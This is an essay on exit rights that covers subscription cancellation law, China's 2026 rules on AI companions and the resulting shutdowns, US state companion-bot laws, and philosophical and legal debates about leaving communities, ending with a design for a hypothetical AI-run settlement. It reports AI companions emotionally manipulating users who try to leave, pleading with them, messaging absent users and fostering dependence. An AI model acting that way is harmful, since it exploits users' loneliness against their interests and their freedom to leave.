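In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership program. According to the FTC's complaint, customers could join with one or two clicks, but cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. The company simplified the process shortly before the FTC sued. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to let customers cancel by the same method they used to join.

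The FTC had relied on a 2010 statute that requires online sellers to offer "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges but doesn't define "simple". In October 2024 the agency adopted a more precise rule, called click-to-cancel, which required canceling any subscription to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions would have taken effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of costs and benefits. The court did not decide whether the rule was a good one. Without the rule, the FTC has to challenge each company's cancellation process separately, and the case against Amazon took more than two years.

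European consumers can usually withdraw from an online contract within fourteen days without giving a reason. Since June 2026, EU law has required sellers to provide a clearly labeled withdrawal button. These rules work well for someone who bought an AI companion on impulse one evening. But a user who talks to it every weekday will have had only about ten conversations by the deadline. In the Kirk trials, the warm versions of the AI had lost much of their advantage by the twentieth conversation. A six-week window would suit AI companions better. After the fourteen days, the user's ability to cancel depends on the contract and national law. Germany, for example, has required a separate button for canceling ongoing contracts since 2022.

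These rules address only fees and tedious menus, such as Prime's cancellation pages. They don't help a customer who stays with an AI because he worries it would be lonely without him.

### What China's Measures require

On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on July 15. The Measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and offer sustained emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt unless they offer such interaction.

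Article 19 of the Measures comes closest to an exit right. According to シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, providers must offer a convenient way out of the service. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not hinder the user's exit by continuing the interaction. Singer and Sheehan note in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026) that an earlier draft gave this protection only to users of "emotional companionship services", a term it left undefined. The final version covers every service to which the Measures apply.

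The manipulative replies in the farewell study would probably break this rule, including Jessie's claim that she had one more thing to say. But Article 19 deals with ending a conversation, and the Measures contain nothing about canceling a subscription or closing an account. It is also unclear whether Article 19 covers what a companion does after the user has left. *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时* (刘, 任 and 陈, 2026), an article in China's *Economic Observer*, reports that some products message users who have stayed away for a few days to ask whether they are seeing someone else.

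Article 8 might cover such messages. It forbids providers from catering to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It also forbids psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Keeping a user for two extra minutes hardly fits the second ban, but blocking her after a quarrel and charging her for the messages she needs to win the companion back fits much better.

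Under Article 10, providers may not offer a service whose goals include replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. A company could reply that its only goal was longer conversations. The ban on excessive catering to users applies whatever the company's goal, but nobody has said how much catering is excessive. The Measures don't mention a limit, though regulators could base one on trials like Kirk's.

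Providers must also remind users of the time whenever they use the service for more than two hours without a break. In the full text of the rules, this applies to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reads as if it applied only to users who show signs of dependence. Those users get an additional notice that they are talking to an AI.

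Many heavy users would never see the two-hour reminder. 刘 and colleagues put average use of the American app Character.AI at 75 to 80 minutes a day. Even someone who chats for five hours a day can avoid the reminder by splitting the time into sessions of less than two hours. A daily total would be a better trigger, and a limit set by the user, as in the Allcott experiment, would be better still.

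Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chats. Providers also need clear consent to pass chats to third parties, unless another law allows it, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in them. The article does not require copies to be in a format that another service could read, and it does not cover the character. Under Article 20, a provider that stops offering a service must tell its users in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. The article sets no minimum notice period, so a day's warning might be enough.

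Penalties start with warnings and orders to correct the problem. A provider that refuses, or whose violation is serious, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If someone's life or health suffers, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Amazon's settlement was more than 80,000 times that. But regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must check that an app has completed its safety assessment before listing it. For a company the size of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and Doubao, these powers are a much greater threat than the fine.

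The user has fewer powers. He can complain to the provider, which must answer, but the Measures give him no right to damages. He therefore has to rely on officials to enforce the duty in Article 19.

### The closures of July 2026

Tencent removed custom companions from its Yuanbao app on June 30. On July 3, ByteDance and Alibaba said they would do the same in Doubao and Qwen on July 15, the day the Measures took effect. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen had 167 million, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. Neither company has published how many users had a companion. ByteDance's last figure is from 2024, when Doubao's 26 million monthly users had created more than 8 million custom agents.

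The first effect of a law securing the right to leave was to make many people leave who did not want to. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had never dated, had exchanged 280,000 messages with her Doubao boyfriend in a little over a year. *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (The Star, 2026) reports her saying that she had felt unable to go on living and had done nothing at home but cry. The Measures require providers to comfort users in such distress and encourage them to seek help, but only while they provide the service, and hers was about to close. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) reports that Li Linlin, 24, had written and received about 700,000 words over two years and never said goodbye.

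Some users lost AI agents that weren't partners. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a user named Tang, who had given her agents the personalities of characters from her own stories and talked to them to work out the plots. She lost them too, although the ban on inducing dependence had little to do with how she used them.

These accounts come from people willing to talk to reporters, and nobody has surveyed Doubao's users as a whole, so the accounts show that some losses were severe but not how common such losses were. A founder of a failed companion company told 刘 and colleagues that most users were not very deeply attached to their characters, and that many opened one character after another without writing anything.

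Doubao users could view their old chats until October 15 and save them by taking screenshots or sharing the text, but they could not export everything at once. One woman who thought she had tens of thousands of messages would have had to scroll through them and tick each one. Qwen's users lost access to their settings and conversations at the shutdown.

The Next Web's article states that the Measures give users no right to take their data with them. Article 16 does give them a right to copy their chats, but it doesn't specify how long the option must last after a service closes. It also took effect on the day Qwen's companions disappeared, when their users had nothing left to copy. A law could fix this fairly easily by requiring providers to keep chats available for some months after a closure and to supply them in one file.

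ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app it owns. They could create a new character there or rebuild the old one from its description, but the companion's memories did not transfer. Tang gave up on the app because of the advertisements and because the characters easily fell out of role. Another user's in-app energy ran out after 15 or 20 minutes, and to continue she had to wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. The rules were supposed to protect users from dependence, but these users moved from a mostly free general-purpose app to one that charged for more time with a companion.

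### How far the law caused the closures

In its notice, ByteDance attributed the closure to an adjustment of product functions and did not mention the law. But an employee told 刘 and colleagues that the Measures were the direct cause, and that closing the feature before the deadline was the cheapest way to avoid the risk. Users had made an enormous number of agents, and the company could not tell which ones were companions. Some people had formed romances with agents meant for practicing a spoken language.

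Zhang Linghan, a law professor, gives a similar explanation in *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026). She says the platforms worried about tools that turn into companions as the conversation goes on, and closed access to all agents because they could not inspect every one.

The vague scope of the Measures made this worse. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes a 78-year-old woman in Changchun who asks her smart speaker about the weather and what to wear. She also thanks it, and she feels more at ease with it around because her children can't always be there. It is hard to say whether that is sustained emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan summarize a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards. An exchange would count as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the AI recognizes the user's emotions, that recognition affects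 its replies, and it responds in a structured, empathetic style. Many ordinary chatbots would meet all three whenever a user wrote that he'd had a terrible day. In early July the authorities had still not issued detailed standards, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026).

Still, the Measures did not require the closures, since they forbid virtual partners only for minors. MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, told 刘 and colleagues that it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes to its business. Unlike MiniMax, whose product is companions, ByteDance and Alibaba had added them to general assistants, where they earned little. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called the closures a way to stop spending on companions that brought high risk and low returns.

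Companions had also become more expensive to run since they started using voice and images. Even a company that only offers companions can fail. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, when it had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Most likely, the law determined when the companions closed, and low returns determined which companies preferred closing them to complying. Doubao might have dropped them eventually without any law, but it is hard to believe that three large competitors would all have done so within about two weeks.

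The companies could have warned their users earlier under the same law. They had known its final text since April 10, 96 days before it took effect, but ByteDance and Alibaba told no one until 12 days before, which was less notice than the 15 days OpenAI gave for GPT-4o. They may have spent the spring looking for a way to comply, but they could have warned users that they might not find one. The regulators could also have helped by letting adults keep existing companions until the technical standards were ready, while stopping the creation of new ones.

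Closing the largest services may also have left the riskier ones with more customers. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that smaller apps kept running, and that if users move to them, regulators will again be looking for harm after it has happened. When 冯 tested one such app after July 15, it had added identity checks but still offered many sexually suggestive characters. On July 20 the authorities announced a campaign against such services. Maoxiang's privacy policy stated that it "may" verify a user's age.

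### American and European rules

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares their main provisions. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing the user to help. These requirements are most of what the laws do for adults, though several states also bar chatbots from posing as therapists or other professionals. Washington also requires providers to stop a chatbot from telling anyone it is human.

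Limits on design mostly protect minors. Ten of the laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add duties when the user is a minor. These usually include blocking sexual content, giving parents controls, and taking reasonable steps to prevent emotional manipulation and rewards for staying longer. Connecticut is stricter and forbids offering a minor any companion that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions. According to Just Security, the tactics banned in Oregon and Washington include messages that simulate abandonment. From January 2027, companions in Washington will therefore not be allowed to beg minors to stay, though they may still do this with adults.

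None of the twelve laws appears to give adults an exit right. A further New York law, from October 2026, is for minors, and the EU's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, is also about young people, so neither would help the lonely man much.

The American laws have one advantage over China's in enforcement. California lets users who suffer harm sue the provider for damages, while the Chinese rules depend on officials. A lawsuit usually comes too late to help someone leave, but the prospect of one gives a company a reason to fix its product even if regulators take no interest.

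An article in Just Security argues that the United States should follow China in treating emotional dependence as a risk at every age, preferably in a federal law. The July closures are a reason for caution, because companies could not tell what would count as dependence or emotional interaction and so closed everything that might. A rule like Article 19 is much easier to follow. A provider can stop the conversation when the user asks without having to define dependence, and a regulator can check compliance by simulating a few hundred goodbyes, as the farewell study did. American states could adopt that article for adults without the rest of the Measures, and could add the cancellation duties that Amazon accepted.

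The table compares these laws by the exit barriers they remove for the people they cover.

| Exit barrier | China's Measures | US state companion laws | Amazon's Prime settlement | EU withdrawal button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Remain | Remain | Removed | Removed for 14 days |
| Obstructive interface | Removed for ending a conversation | Remains | Removed | Removed for 14 days |
| Emotional pressure | Banned when the user leaves | Limited for minors in most states | Remains | Remains |
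| Lost data and history | Users may copy their chats | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Other people staying | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Changed preferences | Providers may not induce dependence | Limited for minors in most states | Remain | Remain |

In China, a user who wants to stop paying for an AI companion may still have trouble finding out how to cancel. Users in the United States who find the cancellation menu may still face pleas from the companion to stay. A country could adopt both kinds of rules, and they would work better together, but no law in the table would help the four men who play cards on Thursdays.

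### Whether such laws are paternalistic

Li Linlin told Fu that losing her companion was "like we were forced to be separated by our parents". Yolanda Ma, who studies AI governance, also describes China's approach as paternalistic, meaning that the government tries to prevent problems before they occur. More generally, paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes only to make sure a choice is voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides even voluntary choices.

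Much of the Measures is not even softly paternalistic. A user who wants to keep talking loses nothing if other users can stop when they ask to, copy their chats and get advance notice of a closure. The two-hour reminder interrupts him, but he can ignore it. The ban on manipulation is at most soft paternalism, because it protects his ability to decide for himself.

The ban on inducing dependence is harder to defend. Some adults want a companion that dotes on them. Yan said hers let her experience unconditional love, which she found hard to get elsewhere. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, was not especially attached to AI, but she had no friends of her own age when she moved to Chengdu for her first job. She needed someone who would put up with her, and "AI did the work". A law that stops a company from selling Yan such a companion restricts her as well as the company.

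Defenders of the ban can answer that a companion changes what its users want, so their wish to keep it proves little. Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that users hear exactly what they want to hear and may find it harder to accept people who don't oblige them. That may be right, but marriage and joining a choir also change what people want, so the objection would have to be to how the companion does it. A narrow reading of Article 8 fits this objection fairly well, because the article refers to excessive catering that both induces dependence and damages real relationships. On that reading, a provider could sell Yan an affectionate companion, but not one that flattered her into dropping her friends.

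Sixth Tone interviewed a woman surnamed Chen who had modeled her agent on an ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. Her use became an addiction and made her cling to the past when she had hoped to move on. Yet she joined a group to protest the closure, tried Maoxiang, paid for a copy on another platform, and would gladly pay to have the original back. Supporters of the ban could cite her addiction, while opponents could reply that she knows about it and still wants the agent. Her wish to have it back would be more informative if she had spent some weeks without any version of him. She went straight from one copy to the next, so the closure didn't give her a break that might have helped her tell whether she wanted the companion.

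Lumi Yu, a 21-year-old student, decided to give up AI relationships and take up hobbies. Her reasons were that a platform can always change or face a crackdown, and that withdrawal hurts too much. The law itself helped make AI companionship insecure, so her decision does not clearly show that the ban succeeded.

Many Chinese suspect that the government has another motive, which is to get people to have more children. Song told Fu that any app that keeps women too engaged to give birth "gets banned". If that were the aim, soft paternalism couldn't justify the rules, because they wouldn't be for the users' good. The Measures don't mention births, and they encourage the use of companions for elderly people and in childcare. The stated concern with mental health is also plausible, given the suicides of young Americans that preceded the rules. But the government doesn't explain its reasons very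 fully, so it can't expect everyone to believe that it is acting for the users' good.

The objection carries less weight for minors, whose consent is already doubtful, but protecting them can still deprive them of something they value. 刘 and colleagues describe a student about to enter her last year of high school, whose classmates had mocked her because of a disability in her leg. She had told her agent never to look down on her. When she mentioned the leg, it described how it would push her along at sunset on a trip abroad, and didn't keep sending her to the doctor. Closing the app did not give her a person to talk to, though she may well have been better off with one.

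Lv reports that some users proposed verifying identities or charging for access, so that adults could keep their companions while children could not. Identity checks are the better option. A fee would keep out many children, but it would also give the provider a stronger reason to hold on to the adults who pay it. However, identity checks would require people to attach their legal names to very intimate conversations, and minors in China already get around such checks with an adult's number.

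Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, prefers better platform regulation to bans, and wants users to have ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters elsewhere. That would respect the people in these reports more than the closures did, but it wouldn't help someone who never asks to leave. Only the ban on inducing dependence is meant to help that person. For adults, a milder rule could achieve some of what that ban is meant to. Companions would start out fairly reserved, and users could choose a more affectionate one after a month, once someone outside the company had talked to them about it. Under such a rule, Yan could still have her boyfriend, but she would have to wait until August.

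## Exit rights from whole communities

When Doubao's companions were shut down, Yan Yongqi lost a boyfriend but kept her home and her studies. Someone who leaves a whole community can lose their home, their work and almost everyone they know on the same day. Communities run by an AI are still mostly imaginary, but philosophers have argued for decades about what people need to be able to leave one of any kind, and judges have dealt with the question for longer.

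### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like. Someone who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, and believes they are writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out of the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Nozick thought people would have good reasons to refuse, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. Philosophers mostly use the example against hedonism, the view that how a life feels is all that makes it good for the person living it.

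They have paid less attention to the break, which is a procedure for renewing consent. Its one great merit is that she chooses while the machine is off. But she would be comparing two years of remembered triumphs with an afternoon in a clinic. Her friends would have managed without her for two years, and nobody has arranged a place for her to live if she says no.

Experiments suggest another problem with the break. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in such a machine by mistake, and that they could disconnect. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46 percent chose to stay. Of those told that they were really in prison, 87 percent chose to stay, as did half of those told that they were really rich artists in Monaco. If people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, more of them should have left. De Brigard (2025),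 in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still holds that a preference for the status quo and a dislike of risk may explain why people refuse the machine.

Dan Weijers tried to remove status quo bias from Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, so neither is the status quo. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5 percent of 82 people said Boris should choose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than chose it in Nozick's version. Weijers attributes 12 of those points to removing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing distractions. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, he calls status quo bias the best explanation of why people refuse the machine, but by these figures it accounts for less than a third of the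 difference.

It may also be sensible to prefer the life one already has. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships. A woman who learns that her life is simulated may stay in it for her husband, even if he is simulated too. Her reason for staying would be stronger in a real community, where her husband would be real.

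Whether someone chooses a life plugged in depends partly on which life she is used to when she is asked. Familiarity inclines her to refuse at first, and to stay once she has been plugged in for two years. A ten-hour break is too short to change what she is used to.

### Communities that anyone may leave

Later in the same book, Nozick describes a utopia of many communities, with a framework that lets people found, join and leave them. A community may impose rules that a government could not justify imposing on everyone, such as a ban on private property, because its members chose it and may go elsewhere. Nozick first imagines that anyone can create a world and that everyone in it can leave for a world of their own, so a ruler who exploited his subjects would soon be alone. In reality, moving costs money, people may not know where else they could go, and some communities try to keep their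 members. Nozick therefore allows for a central authority that can enforce the right to leave. He also thinks someone must make sure children learn about the alternatives, though their own community may object.

The blogger Scott Alexander worked out a similar idea in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines groups of like-minded people settling a chain of empty islands. A central government called UniGov stops them from invading or polluting one another and enforces freedom of movement. If the atheist daughter of conservative Christians wants to leave, she can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy. If anyone puts the slightest pressure on her to stay, UniGov destroys her city. That threat would deter most parents, but it might also deter a daughter who loves her parents from reporting them.

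Alexander sees that a child may not know she can leave, or may feel that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore restricts how parents may bring up children, and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands and how to ask to leave. Adults get less help. Each community decides how much contact it has with the outside, so a man of fifty may have heard nothing about the other islands since he was at school. Alexander would also charge some leavers higher taxes. This is an exit barrier, but there is a decent argument for it, since it is meant to stop families from using one island's expensive schools and then moving somewhere cheaper.

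### Kukathas and Okin on whether exit is enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies on exit more heavily than almost anyone. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that the state should leave communities alone, even harsh ones, as long as their members may leave and have somewhere to go. He accepts that some communities will do serious harm, but thinks a state that corrected them would be forcing its own morality on people who don't share it. Fagan's *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’ in the Political Theory of Cultural Diversity* (2006) quotes him as calling exit an "inalienable right" and the individual's only fundamental one.

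Kukathas doesn't think a high cost makes someone less free to leave. He imagines someone offering him a billion dollars to remain a chief executive instead of becoming a professor. Leaving would be extremely expensive, but he could still do it. The example is a bit too easy, because he would keep everything he had before the offer. Hutterites live in Christian farming communities that own all their land in common, and members who leave take nothing with them.

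Susan Moller Okin had already disputed this reliance on exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She accepted that the right to leave must override any right of the group, but argued that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and grow up believing that a woman's place is with her husband's family. The inequality also affects those who stay, because leaders have much more reason to listen to a man who could plausibly leave than to his wife.

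Kukathas can reply that poor and powerless people do leave. Amish elders rarely defect, he notes, while by one older estimate about a fifth of Amish people leave, although their schooling stops at about fourteen. But we can't tell from those who left how many others wanted to. Even the right to leave and practical help aren't always enough. Britain's Forced Marriage Unit, which helps people escape marriages their families force on them, has found safe housing for some who then went back to their families because they were lonely.

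Fagan describes an obstacle to leaving that goes deeper than prohibitions and threats of banishment. A culture can shape a person so thoroughly that leaving would mean becoming someone else. He draws on research by Sawitri Saharso about abused Hindu wives in the Netherlands, who had the same legal right to divorce as anyone. "My culture is like blood coursing through every vein in my body", one woman wrote. She also called the honor she was supposed to uphold false, so she could still criticize it. Fagan concedes that some women can reflect and leave, but denies that theorists can assume all of them can.

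Kukathas would answer that "a person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free". That may be true of freedom, but it isn't true of consent. A man is free to leave if nobody would stop him, but if he stays only because the community lied to him about life outside, his staying doesn't make what it does to him permissible. Kukathas's argument is a better reason to limit what governments may do to groups with deep convictions than to conclude that their members have consented. It would also do little to protect a company that ran a settlement for profit, because a company has no conscience for the state to respect.

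In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, Ben-Porath (2010) would keep exit rights narrow and focus more on what happens after people leave. Her example is Franky, who left a polygamous sect in his late teens and lost most of his ties to his family. She recommends laws that let runaway teenagers act as legal adults, colleges that seek out former members, and services like those for immigrants. Some theorists would make a Hutterite colony save a few thousand dollars for each person who leaves. Ben-Porath thinks the public should pay, since the colony is already losing a member and the wider society is gaining one.

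This helps people who have decided to go, but Ben-Porath also cites the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar's objection that exit makes the victim give up her whole world while the people who mistreated her stay. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that state intervention versus exit rights is a false choice, and that theorists miss better options because they overlook the state's part in making women vulnerable. In the 2000s, for example, a woman who came to Britain to marry generally had to wait at least two years before she could get most public benefits. A government that wanted her to be able to leave a bad marriage could have started by changing that rule.

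People always lose something when they leave a community. The political theorist Jacob Levy points out that a culture people could leave without losing anything would hardly be a culture. The lonely man would miss his Thursday card game wherever he moved, but an exit right can reasonably aim to let him keep his savings.

### A woman who gave her property to a sisterhood

In 1868 a London vicar introduced Allcard, a 26-year-old woman, to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican religious community. Her wealthy father had died that year. She joined in 1870, took a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience, then gave the head of the sisterhood, Miss Skinner, large sums of money and some railway stock. According to Allen (2022), members could not seek outside advice without Skinner's consent. When Allcard talked of leaving, Skinner told her she was bound for life. Allcard left in 1879 to become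 a Catholic, and in 1885 she sued in *Allcard v Skinner* to recover £10,171, roughly £1.3 million in 2020 money.

The trial judge found that Allcard had given freely, because she had known the rules when she joined and her brother, a barrister, had advised her. The Court of Appeal looked instead at her situation when she made the gifts. It found no evidence that anyone had pressed her, and Skinner had spent the money on the poor, not on herself. But the judges thought religious influence so powerful that they presumed it had produced the gifts unless Skinner could show otherwise. She couldn't, mainly because Allcard had not been free to get independent advice. Allcard still recovered nothing, because she had waited six years after leaving to make her claim.

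The appeal judges' approach suits an AI-managed community well. A person's agreement to join doesn't cover everything he hands over while living there, and the community has to prove that a large gift was freely given. The approach also doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. In an Australian case from 2002, a woman gave her family home to the founders of a Hare Krishna community, who had told her that the gift was too large. The judge still found undue influence. Even when the recipient gives an honest warning, the giver still needs advice from someone with no stake in the gift.

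Allen complains that courts still haven't explained when religious influence becomes undue, and that they pay too little attention to the beliefs the giver freely accepted. The complaint is fair, because a court that reversed every large gift would be treating devout people as incompetent. One appeal judge described Allcard as infatuated with the life, but saw no sign that she could not manage her own affairs. Requiring her to see an outside adviser before giving would respect her more than reversing the gift.

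Her lost claim is a reason not to rely on lawsuits. Someone who has just left a community may be ashamed, short of money or half inclined to go back, and may not see a lawyer for years. Members who never had property of their own are even worse off. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give two expelled Hutterites any share of their colony's assets. It would be better to set money aside for leavers before anyone moves in.

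### Whether a person can give up the right to leave

Skinner told Allcard that she was bound for life. Suppose Allcard had agreed to that in writing, with good advice. John Stuart Mill considered a more extreme agreement in *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill argued that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom", because society normally lets people decide for themselves out of respect for their liberty, and this man would be using his liberty to give up all future use of it.

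Nozick disagreed, and believed a free system would let people sell themselves. Joel Feinberg objected that Mill's argument was itself paternalistic, since it overrules the choice a man makes now to protect choices he might make later. Feinberg thought a better reason not to enforce such contracts was that nobody could be confident enough that the man had agreed voluntarily. Mill's argument also seems to forbid too much, because the patient who stopped dialysis gave up all his future choices too. But the patient's death left nobody to be held against his will, whereas a master has to hold his slave that way every day.

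The philosopher Michael Otsuka suggests that a voluntary choice is enough to create a lifelong commitment. *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004), a blog post about his book, answers that the law already limits how far promises bind people. Bankruptcy lets people escape hopeless debts, and divorce bad marriages, so that one decision doesn't settle the rest of their lives. But the original promise still has consequences, since people who go bankrupt usually lose their assets and divorced people may owe support.

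Medical ethicists have had the same argument about research. Eric Chwang argued in 2008 that participants should sometimes be able to waive their right to withdraw, because people can give up most of their rights and a study that ends after some months is nothing like slavery. In 2010, Terrance McConnell defended the usual view that the right is inalienable. That same year, Owen Schaefer and Alan Wertheimer argued that the right protects people who know less than the researchers, can't hedge against a bad result, face risks that nobody fully understands, and let others intrude on their bodies. They also argued that it helps the public trust research.

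Most of these reasons apply to a community run by an AI. The company knows far more than a new resident about how people change there. He can't hedge by living half his life somewhere else, and in the early years nobody knows the long-term effects. The only reason that doesn't apply is intrusion on the body, though an AI that adapts to him all day may intrude on his mind. So he should not be able to waive the right to leave, even for five years. Such a waiver differs from the Dutch teacher's directive, which binds her only during an illness that ends.

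A village that depends on its one doctor does have good reason to want her to promise to stay for five years. But when people break a promise to work, the law usually makes them pay rather than forcing them to do the job. A resident could likewise agree to give a month's notice, or to forfeit a bonus if she left early. Mill thought that agreements about money were the main kind that people might never be free to withdraw from.

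### Offers that few people could refuse

An exit right presupposes that someone was entitled to make the offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned this in "Devil's Offers", an essay of 25 December 2008. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, summarizes its warning that it is dangerous to live where a single failure of resolve can lead to permanent addiction. His example is John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which superintelligent machines will give people almost anything they ask for. Citizens may edit their own brains or disappear into pleasure, and the law forbids anyone to rescue them, so they have to be strong every day of their lives.

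Yudkowsky doesn't want to take away powers that people have earned. If someone has to study neuroscience for years before he can rewire his own pleasure centers, he will probably be wiser by the time he can do it. Handing him the finished procedure would give him the power without the years of study. Yudkowsky once thought that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. He came to think that it might do better to withhold some of those options, and that people who object may be overestimating how well they choose.

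The argument depends heavily on the superintelligence being benevolent. A company that sells places in a settlement will not withhold its most tempting offer, and nobody should want it to decide what adults may hear about. Still, the essay identifies a problem that exit rights do not address. If an environment is so attractive that hardly anyone who spends a week there ever wants to leave, the important decision is whether to go there in the first place.

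Entry should therefore be slow. A company could require three visits over six months, make the AI less friendly than usual during them, and let nobody sign up while visiting. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* offers a different kind of protection. Alexander mentions that he couldn't resist the free donuts in the doctors' lounge when he was on a diet, and his islanders can found a community where nobody leaves out open boxes of them. People who don't trust themselves with an AI-run settlement could similarly ask never to be invited to one.

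### A specification for an invented settlement

Recent writing about leaving digital communities mostly concerns online platforms, and the 2026 laws on AI companions deal with conversations and chat records. Neither covers someone who relies on one AI for housing, work and meeting people. Suppose the company behind the lonely man's companion opens Fernhill, a settlement for 300 adults. The AI assigns housing, plans work and meals, and introduces residents to each other. The man sells his flat, pays €60,000 and signs up for five years.

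| Provision | Rule at Fernhill |
|---|---|
| Outside contact | Calls, letters and visitors reach residents without going through the AI. A resident may turn them away, but the company may not. |
| Independent adviser | Each resident chooses an adviser from outside, who meets him alone before he joins, before he gives the company any large sum, and once a year. |
| Exit fund | An outside trustee holds the €60,000 and pays the company €12,000 at the end of each year. A leaver gets the rest, plus €4,500 for living costs. |
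| Portable records | Within a week of asking, he gets his health, work and money records and his conversations in files that other services can read. |
| Somewhere to go | The company rents flats in the nearest town, and any leaver may use one for six months. |
| Time away | He spends two weeks a year outside without the AI, and six weeks before he can sign for another term. |
| Enforcer | A public inspectorate with its own staff and computers can visit unannounced, fine the company and put in new managers. |

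The company has to house the resident for the full five years and can't change the AI's character without asking him, but he can leave on any day. If he leaves after two years, he gets back €36,000 and the €4,500. The same rules apply if the company expels him, because otherwise it could avoid these payments by driving residents out.

Ben-Porath wants the public to pay for exit funds because the communities are often marginal and already lose something when a member leaves. But Fernhill is a business, so it should pay the €4,500 itself. It should give the money to the trustee before the resident moves in, so that he would still get it if the company went bankrupt, as Leggett's did.

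Residents may like the provision for outside contact least. Some will have come to get away from relatives, and Alexander would let a whole island shut out the rest of the world. At Fernhill each resident decides for himself whether to accept contact, and can change his mind without asking anyone. If he turns his brother away, a person should write and deliver the message, because an AI could make the refusal sound final.

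The adviser would have helped Allcard, but one meeting a year will not reveal much if the resident spends the other 364 days with the AI. He may even ask it what to tell the adviser. It would help if the same adviser saw him every year and kept notes, so she could notice if he stopped mentioning his brother. The company should pay a fixed fee into a common pool and have no say in which advisers get work.

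It is harder to guarantee people another kind of community to move to than to guarantee them a flat. Karl Marx observed that a wage laborer can leave any particular employer but not employers as a whole. Similarly, if AI systems ran most towns, a man who left Fernhill might only be moving to a town run by a different AI. Even people who set out to escape management tend to end up with it again. Grimmelmann (2025), in *Cyber-Libertarian Exit*, notes that all but the smallest online communities develop a bureaucracy to moderate posts, and compares this to the many animals that have evolved into something like a crab. The inspectorate should therefore keep some ordinary housing in the region outside any AI's control, even if few people want it.

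The lonely man may also stay at Fernhill because his friends do. The specification can lower that barrier but not remove it. Residents could tell the adviser in confidence that they would leave if certain others did, and she would tell them once enough of them had said so. The company would then have to offer them flats on the same street. That might have let the four men who play cards on Thursdays leave together, if they all wanted to go.

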